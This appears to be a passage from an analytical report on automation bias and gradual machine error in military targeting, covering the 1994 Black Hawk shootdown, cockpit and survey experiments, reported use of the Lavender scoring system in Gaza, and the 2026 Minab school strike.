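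The Air Force investigated 14 officers. Only Wang faced a court-martial, for dereliction of duty, and the court acquitted him. One officer received a reprimand as non-judicial punishment, nine received administrative letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and three faced no action. In August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing, the Air Force's chief of staff added criticism of seven officers to their permanent or selection records. He also disqualified both pilots from aviation service for three years and barred three AWACS officers from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

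The reasoning in these cases shows how hard it was to blame one person. The officer who examined the AWACS crew advised against homicide charges because the pilots' misidentification was an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". The wingman was charged with negligent homicide, but another investigator concluded that the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman replied, which relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. The Air Force dropped the charge. GAO could not rule out improper influence on the disciplinary decisions because the Pentagon refused to let it interview the officers who had handled them.

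The lead pilot probably bears the most responsibility, but his mistake does not excuse the others who could have stopped the attack. The helicopters were no threat to him, and the mission director told GAO that the fighters had time to return to Turkey, refuel and still catch them. The wingman could have said that he had not identified the helicopters. The AWACS controllers who knew about the helicopters could have told those directing the F-15s, and *'Multiple Errors' Cited in Iraq Copter Tragedy* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) judged that this would almost certainly have prevented the deaths.

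Investigators could not trace the failed identification to a particular device. Tests found nothing wrong with the lead F-15's IFF equipment, but the wingman's could not display Mode IV signals from the test set. The missile strikes and crashes destroyed one helicopter's transponder and damaged the other's too badly for investigators to tell whether it had fully worked. Nobody could repeat the radio queries, whereas Skeel could recalculate the Patriot's clock error from the way the computer stored a number.

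An Air Force task force nevertheless concluded that the shootdown did not indicate a larger problem. It named two crew failures: the AWACS crew gave the pilots an inaccurate picture, and the pilots misidentified the helicopters. But the remedies suggest that there was a larger problem, since within a day commanders added helicopter flight times to the tasking order, and the Air Force later recertified every AWACS crew.

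### Does drift explain too much?

People in every large organisation depart from written procedure, usually without harm. Investigators tend to call this drift only after an accident. If the lead pilot had made a second pass and recognised the Black Hawks, the same habits might have looked like sensible flexibility. Drift describes the 1,000 safe days as well as the fatal one, so it cannot explain why they ended differently. An Air Force official counted more than 130 mistakes behind the shootdown, but nobody made a similar count for an ordinary day, so the total cannot explain the difference either.

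Leveson and colleagues argue that the AWACS crews' practice appeared safe until the helicopters flew deeper into the zone and stayed longer than usual. But GAO describes flights beyond Zakhu to Kurdish villages as part of the helicopters' regular work, so earlier crews had presumably taken similar risks. Chance probably had a lot to do with when the accident happened.

The danger was visible before the shootdown, although the objection is right that no one could have predicted the shootdown itself from drift. The helicopter pilots had complained six months earlier, and a week before the shootdown the F-15 pilots ignored the order to break off. On any ordinary morning, an inspector who asked an F-15 pilot and a helicopter pilot which friendly aircraft would be in the zone at the start of the day would have got different answers.

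Inspectors can also narrow the search by looking for shortcuts that break a rule another group relies on. Entering the zone before the fighters was more dangerous than most shortcuts because the F-15 pilots' belief about who was there affected whether they would shoot. This test would still flag many harmless habits, and we can't tell how many from a single accident.

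## Experiments on people who receive faulty machine advice

In an experiment, researchers can decide when the machine is wrong and give people other evidence that is always right. They can then tell whether people erred because they trusted the machine too much or because they had too little information, which the investigators of the Patriot losses could not do. Psychologists were running such experiments for aircraft cockpits by the early 1990s, and political scientists have since tested civilians and military cadets on a simple military task.

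### Students with an imperfect cockpit aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared how 80 students performed a simplified flight task with and without a computer aid. Each student kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. For half of the students, a computer aid also announced events and recommended a response. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

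*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the same experiment, describes 100 events spread over eight short flights. The aid gave no alert for six of the events, and for six others it gave a recommendation that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without an alert (41 percent), compared with 0.18 (3 percent) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations (65 percent). Only one of them followed none, and 23 percent followed all six.

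Over all 100 events, the aided students responded correctly to an average of 88.67 and the unaided students to 83.68, because correct advice helped more often than wrong advice hurt. The 1999 paper's statement that the unaided students outperformed the others is true only of the events where the aid failed.

But the aid also changed where people went wrong. The aided students made about 11 errors each, more than six of them on the 12 events where the aid failed. Someone who measured only overall accuracy would have correctly concluded that the aid was useful, but missed that the students often failed to catch its mistakes. A gradual error could go unnoticed in the same way, since a staff's average results can improve while its errors increasingly match the software's.

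The aid gave correct recommendations 94 percent of the time, but the students put the figure at about 82 percent. They still followed it when perfect instruments contradicted it, so a high opinion of the aid does not explain their behavior. A more likely explanation is that checking takes effort. People also tend to work less hard when they share a task, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the same tendency when the partner is a computer.

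Professional pilots did no better in a test that Aviation Today describes. During a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the cockpit display showed a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

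### Constant reliability and missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people monitor a machine less well when its reliability never changes. Forty participants flew a simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer monitored the system for faults, and they had to catch any fault it missed. For some participants, the computer caught the same share of faults throughout. For others, that share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose computer had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the faults it missed.

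*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on a version with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, of which the computer caught either 14 or nine. After the fourth block, participants whose computer varied in reliability detected more than 80 percent of the faults it missed. Those whose computer's reliability stayed constant kept detecting few of the missed faults, and whether the computer caught 14 or nine made no significant difference.

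For the last 20 minutes, the computer detected no faults. Participants who were used to constant reliability then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the others. Participants had little to alert them when the computer missed a fault, because a green "OK" light stayed on and the fault corrected itself after ten seconds if nobody noticed it.

The 1993 experiments also showed that people caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. Monitoring suffered when people had to divide their attention, as military staff normally must, since they also choose weapons, estimate civilian harm and work to a deadline.

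### Advice that gets worse slowly

A system that is slowly getting worse looks to its users much like one whose reliability is constant. In the 1992 experiment, the computer caught 14 faults in one ten-minute block and nine in the next. If the same decline took a year, its detection rate would fall by about 0.6 percentage points a week. With 100 faults a week, the number it missed would rise by less than one each week. Nobody comparing one week with the next would see a difference, so users would lack the contrast that seems to have kept people alert in the experiment.

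This is an inference, because the researchers alternated the advice's reliability rather than letting it decline gradually. Experiments in which advice gradually worsens appear to be rare, even among those published in 2025 and 2026. Neither of the two military studies described below is one, because in both the advice is randomly right or wrong in each round. The main claim about gradual errors, that people notice them less than sudden errors of the same size, therefore rests mostly on case histories and on experiments that address other questions.

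A direct test would not be difficult. Two groups would each work through 20 sessions of 100 cases. In one group, the advice would be wrong in five cases in the first session and in one more case each session after that, reaching 24 in the last. In the other group, it would be wrong in five cases per session for the first ten sessions and in 24 per session for the last ten. Both groups would receive 290 pieces of wrong advice, so if the second group noticed the decline sooner and followed less of the wrong advice, the difference would have to come from the timing of the errors, not their number.

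### A survey in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a military task instead of a cockpit one and surveyed a much larger group, about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Sweden and Japan. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing and tail shape, and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then identified ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some of the features were hidden.

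After most answers, participants saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described this adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. They did so more often when the picture was harder and when the adviser was supposedly well tested. People who had done badly during practice were also more likely to change. After AI advice, those who got no practice answers right changed more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

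Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI into a single score. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent at the lowest score, rose to 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent at the highest. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

The upper end of this curve is based on few people. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from zero to one, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The raw rates peak near the average score of 0.23, but the peak calculated from the fitted model's coefficients is at about 0.42. If the model is right, most participants scored in the range where people who knew more about AI changed their answers more often. A short introductory course might therefore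 make people more dependent on the software, at least at first.

The main analysis also does not measure how often participants were misled, because it counts a change to the right answer the same as a change to the wrong one. About half of the advice was wrong, however the adviser was described. Many participants had little skill at the task, so following the advice could not have made them much less accurate. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, when guessing would give 2.5.

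### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* used the same task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To find out who was misled, the study looked only at the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide.

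| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an estimated share of easy rounds in which it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Agree minus disagree that AI is more accurate than humans | −6.9 points | +26.6 points |

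The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public (8.3 versus 18.2 percent), after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it. The study suggests that military education and training with AI might explain the gap. That is plausible, but knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, as one would expect if AI training had protected the cadets. The cadets also differed from the public in ways the study could not measure. They had won places at a selective academy, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. They took it three years after the public, when AI tools had become much more common.

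The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the young, university-educated public. *What is Human in Judgment?* treats this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the description was uninformative because the advice was correct or incorrect at random, which the cadets had little way of knowing. Officers who rely on a test certificate are in a similar position if the software has become less accurate since the test, so the same habit could leave them more exposed to a gradual error than the table suggests.

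The survey task also left out much of what matters in war. It took the cadets a median of 12 minutes, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. They had no commander waiting for a decision and no earlier weeks of good advice from the same system. In the easy rounds they could always check the right answer for themselves, but an officer deciding whether a warehouse holds weapons usually can't. The task tested only commission errors. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the survey didn't test whether they would miss something when the AI raised no alert. The cadets were also at the start of their careers. More experienced officers might behave differently, and so might the enlisted personnel who handle much of the data.

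The results also provide little evidence about organisations that order their people to rely on the machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* notes that an organisation can use its procedures to make staff trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The Army's Patriot guidance did roughly this, and even a sceptical cadet would have had to follow it.

### When people reject good advice

People also ignore machines that are right, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In the aircraft task, refusals of correct advice seem to far outnumber acceptances of wrong advice, at 44.4 to 3.9 percent for the cadets. On this measure, the cadets were no better than the public.

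Most of these refusals were probably rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer and the cadet kept it. The study counted advice as followed only if the participant changed an answer. It reports 516 rounds for the cadets, which is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, four ninths of them with AI advice, or about 524), so the total seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed. About 258 of the rounds would have had correct advice. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, they would have been wrong in only about 60 of those rounds, but the study records 229 rejections.

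The same way of counting probably understates how much better the cadets handled wrong advice. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. The public's practice scores suggest that their first answers were less accurate. If so, they had fewer chances to be misled than the cadets did, yet they were misled more often.

Algorithm aversion still occurs, and the design of these experiments suggests when to expect it. In the aircraft survey, people had only one thing to do at a time and committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and many kept that answer. In the cockpit experiment, the advice arrived while the students were busy and before they had reached a view, and they followed most of it even when it was wrong. Self-confidence also makes people less likely to follow advice, since those who did well in practice were less willing to change their answers.

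Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people trust a system less after seeing it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. A staff might therefore reject a good system after one obvious error while continuing to follow a worse one whose gradual errors nobody notices. In both cases, they would misjudge how reliable the system is.

### Errors that stay after the machine is gone

People may keep making a faulty aid's mistakes after the aid is removed. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked volunteers to classify images of tissue samples for an invented disease. Some volunteers saw recommendations from a supposed AI that always made the same mistake on one kind of sample. These volunteers made that mistake more often than volunteers without the aid, and they kept making it after the researchers took the aid away, apparently because they had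 learned it as if it were part of the task.

Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied how a bias passes from people to a machine and back to people. Volunteers looked briefly at sets of faces and judged whether each set was more happy or more sad on average. They chose sad slightly more often, about 53 percent of the time. A model trained on their answers chose sad about 65 percent of the time. New volunteers then judged each set themselves before seeing the model's answer. Over time, even the judgements they made before seeing that answer shifted towards sad. People in these experiments often underestimated how much the AI had influenced them.

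The model's bias was constant here, while human judgement changed gradually. The task was trivial compared with choosing targets, so the effect may not be the same size in targeting. But the same loop could form wherever engineers retrain targeting software on the decisions of the staff who use it. For example, the software might slightly overrate night-time truck traffic at warehouses. Analysts who approve its suggestions would learn to find such traffic suspicious and begin to nominate similar warehouses themselves. Engineers would then treat the approvals as correct answers when training the next version.

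This also makes the cause harder to find. An investigator who suspects the software might ask experienced analysts to judge a sample of old cases without it. If they agree with the software, that could mean either that it was right or that they have learned its error. People who have never used the system would make a better comparison, provided they know the work well enough.

### Training, warnings, explanations and accountability

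Governments mostly rely on training. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a 2023 declaration on military AI that asks states to train personnel in a system's limits to reduce automation bias. Experimental support for this is mixed. In a further study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants training specifically about automation bias, which reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Such training might therefore help an analyst question a wrong recommendation, but it would do little for one who never looks at a site because the software ranked it low.

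*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier research, reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, that both experts and beginners show it, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The two findings are compatible if training reduces one kind of error without eliminating it. The cadets' results give some reason for hope about commission errors, but the study did not assign anyone to training, so it cannot show that training was the cause.

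Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events when no alert was given and to follow wrong recommendations. Requiring two officers to approve each target offers less protection than it seems to if both look at the same screen.

Warnings have small and uneven effects. Every aided student in the 1999 experiment had heard that the aid could be wrong, and they still followed most of its wrong recommendations. The experiment had no unwarned group, so they might have done even worse without the warning. In the aircraft surveys, which do allow a comparison, people across all nine countries changed their answers after AI advice only about 1.7 percentage points less often when the AI was still in testing. Only the cadets responded strongly, and the warning did not help them tell a correct recommendation from a wrong one.

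Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies from fields such as healthcare, law and public administration. *What is Human in Judgment?* draws on their review to argue that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. It adds that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For targeting software, this suggests showing the analyst the drone footage and asking for a judgement before revealing the score. This takes extra time, however, and militaries adopt these systems largely to save time.

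Varying what the machine does is a less common idea, but it has some support. Participants in the Parasuraman experiments stayed alert when the machine's reliability changed often. No commander would make targeting software less accurate on purpose, but a staff could get some of the same variation by regularly doing part of the work by hand. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 18 people switched between manual and automated control of one task in ten-minute blocks, and their performance did not drop significantly when they returned to manual control. The experiment did not test whether switching made people better at catching the computer's errors.

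The evidence that accountability reduces errors is weaker than its popularity in military policy suggests. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights and told some of them that they would have to answer for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whatever they had been told. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and it may simply mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. If so, making officers sign for each target would record who was responsible but would not improve the decisions.

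The same pilots were also likely to remember cues that had not been there. When they explained their decisions, they described seeing the evidence they would have expected to see. An officer who approved a bad target could likewise sincerely recall checking footage he never opened, so an investigator would need a log of what was on his screen as well as his account.

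## The Lavender target-scoring system in Gaza

In April 2024, during the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, two news outlets reported that the Israeli military was using software called Lavender to score almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant. According to their sources, staff found the software about 90 percent accurate early in the war, and later lowered the threshold score for marking someone as a target when they ran short of targets. The military denies using AI to predict who is a terrorist and describes Lavender as a database.

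### What the officers described

The report came from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that in earlier wars the military had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after officers had cross-checked the evidence on each one. After 7 October, they said, it treated every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, including junior members whom Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked.

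According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of the armed groups Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 and, at its peak, marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples of suspicious characteristics, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

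About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They concluded it was right about 90 percent of the time, and the military then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and reviewed dozens a day. He checked only that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. Permission to bomb then depended on an estimate of civilian harm. Two officers said the military at one stage allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

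B. also said that on days without enough highly rated targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at his team to bring them more targets. At times the staff used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and the software began to select police officers and civil defence workers. Another officer said he once added about 1,200 names, on his own initiative, to a system that tracked when people came home, because the number of attacks had fallen.

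The two claims that matter most for gradual error each depend largely on one anonymous person. Only B. said that the threshold fell to meet demand, and only one source, who had worked with the data scientists, described a loose definition of "Hamas operative" in the training data. The figure of 37,000 has more support, because four officers gave it.

### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the report. In a public explanation from June 2024, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) call Lavender "a general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. They say that staff regularly update the database and verify its data, and that being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target.

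By the IDF's account, a trained analyst identifies each target and an authorised intelligence officer approves it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike. The rules require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for every strike and forbid approval by category, which contradicts the officers' description of a fixed allowance for junior militants. The IDF also say their tools make analysis more precise and reduce errors.

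The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

The two accounts of human review could both be partly true, because most of the IDF's explanation concerns what procedures require, while the officers described what they did. Practice had also moved away from written rules before the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown. But if the officers are right, superiors authorised the short review, so it was not just a habit that developed among junior staff.

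The disagreement about scoring is harder to reconcile. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a system that rates people by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, while stressing that people make the final decisions. The lecture supports the claim that the military had such software, but it is weaker evidence about Lavender itself, because he described a system first used in 2021, whereas Abraham's sources said Lavender was developed for the current war.

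The IDF acknowledge that another tool, Habsora or "the Gospel", suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to investigate, but they describe no such function for Lavender.

### What has come out since

Nobody outside the military has published Lavender's ratings, its thresholds or the results of the sample check. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the IDF's systems.

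Some later reporting supports parts of the account. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The military had not answered the organisation's detailed questions after almost four months. The Jerusalem Post summarised a Washington Post report of a debate among senior Israeli officers about whether the recommendations of AI tools received enough scrutiny. The debate makes the officers' complaints more believable, but it doesn't confirm the figures of 90 percent and 20 seconds or the changes in threshold.

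The documentary *NAZA*, which Abraham made with Rachel Szor, added testimony in September 2026. Anews' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026) reports that it features 24 anonymous insiders, some of whom describe AI systems that marked large numbers of suspected low-ranking Hamas members. The film builds on Abraham's earlier investigations and may include some of the same sources, so it is not independent confirmation. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* criticises the film-makers for not verifying the testimony independently or asking the IDF to respond. It also points out that the 24 people discuss different subjects, so they do not all corroborate one another.

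Academic work has the same limitation. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their legal and technical study of Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) rely on journalists' accounts of how it works. Woodcock says the IDF describes Lavender as an advanced system to track down and target militants, but this contradicts the IDF's published statements.

The military probably had software that rated people, and at least some officers probably gave its suggestions little scrutiny. The exact figures are much less certain. The following examples use invented numbers, and their arithmetic holds for any system that scores people, whichever account of Lavender is right.

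### Why an accuracy figure stops being true

Checkers reportedly judged that the software had correctly identified 90 percent of the people it flagged. That share depends on the score threshold. Suppose software scores 100,000 people, of whom 5,000 are fighters. A strict threshold flags 60 percent of the fighters and 0.35 percent of everyone else. A looser one flags 80 percent of the fighters and 2 percent of everyone else.

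| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold | Names added by loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 3,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Others flagged | about 330 | 1,900 | about 1,570 |
| Total flagged | about 3,330 | 5,900 | about 2,570 |
| Share who are fighters | 90% | 68% | 39% |

The software has not changed, but the number of people wrongly flagged has risen almost sixfold. Non-fighters outnumber fighters by so much that a small increase in the false positive rate adds many names. In a population the size of Gaza's, an increase of 0.1 percentage points would add more than 2,000 names.

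The last column is the most relevant to what B. described. If the staff have already attacked everyone above the strict threshold and then lower it, the new list contains only the added names. Of the people on that list, 39 percent are fighters, but the officers may still believe that the software is right 90 percent of the time.

A test report could still look much the same, because the software would correctly classify 97.1 percent of all 100,000 people, down only slightly from 97.7 percent.

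The figure also depends on the population. Suppose the staff keep the strict threshold but apply it to a district where only 1,000 of 100,000 people are fighters. The software flags 600 fighters and about 350 others, so only 63 percent of those flagged are fighters. The figure can also change over time within the same population. One of Abraham's sources said that people in Gaza constantly changed phones during the war, lost them or gave them to relatives. A check from the second week would not show how often the software later confused a militant with the new owner of his phone.

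The reported 90 percent accuracy rate does not establish that 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. B. said the 37,000 figure came from the system's peak and varied with the definition of an operative. Abraham does not report which threshold the staff used for the sample, so the number wrongly marked could be much higher.

If commanders knew about the 10 percent error rate and accepted it, as the officers said, the software had not misled them. A gradual error arose if they lowered the threshold and still expected nine out of ten names to be right. One source's remark that "statistically it's fine" suggests that some did. B., however, knew that broader definitions added people who posed little danger to soldiers.

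Some critics reject the idea of error altogether. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion essay for +972, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that political leaders intended mass killing and that AI supplied the means. Abraham has also said that his film is about policy, not mistakes. If they are right, better accuracy figures would not have changed the orders. But an auditor would still need those figures to tell whether commanders chose the policy knowingly or misunderstood it.

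### When the definition of a fighter changes

A loose definition in the training data can have the same effect as a lower threshold. The source who had worked with the data scientists said they trained Lavender partly on employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers. He did not consider these people militants, so he warned that the software would learn to treat a civilian pattern of communication as suspicious across the whole population.

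Suppose 3,000 of the 95,000 non-fighters in the example are police officers and civil defence workers. Engineers label some of them as fighters and retrain the software. At the same threshold, it still flags 3,000 fighters but also flags 40 percent of the police and civil defence workers, or 1,200 people, and about 320 other non-fighters. Only 66 percent of the people flagged are fighters, a slightly lower share than with the looser threshold.

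A sample check might not reveal this. If the checkers use the same loose definition as the engineers, they will count the 1,200 as correct, and the measured accuracy will rise from 90 to 93 percent while the true share of fighters falls from 90 to 66 percent.

Abraham's description of what the check measured is ambiguous. He writes that it measured "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the other 10 percent as people outside its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. The checkers also compared the software's results with intelligence files, which may contain the same mistakes. Their result may therefore measure how often analysts agreed with the software rather than how often it was right.

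Lavender's reported training method makes wrong labels harder to find. Rehak says the software learned from data on a few confirmed militants and a large group of people whose status was unknown. Such data contain no confirmed civilians, so engineers cannot use them to measure directly how often the software flags civilians.

### Why a reviewer does not notice

In the first example, an analyst who reviews 30 names a day would get about three wrong ones at the strict threshold and about ten at the looser one. He would quickly notice the difference if he learned which names were wrong, but no one tells him. At either threshold, each file contains grounds for suspicion, because the software selected the person on those grounds. The experiments on automation bias suggest that reviewers may accept the software's advice too readily, but even a sceptical reviewer would have nothing to compare the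 file with.

Seeing the rating would help only a little. The analyst might notice more 70s and fewer 80s, but he would need to know what share of people with each rating are fighters. Rehak describes the rating as a measure of similarity to known militants, so a rating of 80 does not necessarily mean an 80 percent chance that the person is a militant.

The reported check that a target is a man could catch some mistakes. If one in five of the people wrongly flagged were women, removing them would cut the share of wrong names at the looser threshold only from 32 to 28 percent. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and the check would miss all of these.

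But the share of women among the names could have served as a warning, since it would rise from 2 percent at the strict threshold to about 6 percent at the looser one. A supervisor who counted the women across all analysts would see that something had changed, but an analyst who discarded each one as an isolated mistake probably would not. Nothing in Abraham's report suggests that anyone kept such a count.

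The review the IDF describes should catch more errors, since an analyst who examines the intelligence can reject a weak case. But the analyst might still repeat the software's mistake if he relies on the same phone records. A rise in rejections would reveal a shift only if someone counted them.

Both shifts are easier to see in the totals. In the example, lowering the threshold makes the list 77 percent longer, and using the loose definition makes it 36 percent longer. Someone with the daily totals and a record of every software change could ask whether the number of fighters had really grown that much. According to B., though, his superiors wanted a longer list.

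## The strike on the school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The site had been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, the elite branch of Iran's military. It had been a school for about a decade, but the US targeting database still listed it as a naval facility.

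The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what outsiders know about the findings comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times carried Bloomberg's two main reports, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) in June and *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* in September. Some of the officials took part in the investigation and said they could not share everything. Many later articles repeat Bloomberg's findings without confirming them. The history of the site is better supported because several organisations checked it against satellite images.

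### How a correct entry became wrong

Human Rights Watch's *US/Israel* (2026) reviewed about 40 satellite images from the past 25 years and found that a wall separated the school from the base and that the school had its own entrance from the street. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation dated the fence to between 2013 and 2016, according to Defense One. Commercial images analysed for Bloomberg's September report suggest that the walls and entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

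The database entry was correct when the site was military, but it became wrong because nobody updated it after the site changed. In the Patriot's case in 1991, by contrast, the system's own clock drifted away from the real time. In neither case would the people using the system have seen the error develop.

A single out-of-date entry is an isolated mistake, but the error is gradual when a database slowly goes out of date. Suppose that 1 percent of listed military sites pass into civilian use each year and nobody updates their entries. About 68 of every 1,000 entries would be wrong after seven years and about 182 after 20 years, and they would look exactly like the correct ones.

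The 1 percent figure is invented, but the ages are realistic. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some US targeting data for places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and that staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand old targets there, and the most important ones took more than a year. So the military knew its entries went out of date, and in both cases it updated them only when it needed the data.

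The first chance to correct the Minab entry came in 2019, when an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to MIDB, a database from the 1980s that the Pentagon still treats as its authoritative source on targets. MIDB often depends on manual input, so someone would have had to copy the correction over, and nobody did. GAO described MIDB in 2020 as "unable to meet current needs", and its more automated replacement is years behind schedule.

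It is unclear how explicit the analyst's warning was. Bloomberg's sources mention remarks about changes at the site, while The New York Times had reported earlier that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. A note about new walls would have been much easier to overlook than a note about a school.

Analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but none of them updated the database. This suggests that the unconnected tool was only part of the problem. A link between the two systems would have passed on the 2019 remark, but it would not have helped later reviewers who missed the school or who noticed it and did not correct the entry.

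NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown walls completed by 2017 and a playground visible in 2018. Either the image was older than reported, or it showed signs of a school that nobody recognised. Newer images would have solved the problem of age, but staff might still have missed the signs.

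### From the database to the list of first-day targets

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command, which ran the campaign, gave high priority to the Revolutionary Guard's navy. The Minab site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

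Maven therefore did not find the school and mistake it for a base. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the compound was probably already on a target list the United States had compiled over decades. Several checks stood between that list and the launch.

In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. With Maven, much of this work took several minutes. That work included judging how well each target served the aims of the operation, which would not by itself have revealed a school. But people who spend hours on a list have more chances to notice an old date or an odd picture. Even with the slower method, ten people working for eight hours on 1,000 targets would have had less than five minutes for each.

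Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials. Nobody has explained why they expected this. Palantir added such a function only after the strike, so the lack of a warning in February was no evidence of whether the data was current. Anyone who took it as a sign that the data was current would have shown automation bias.

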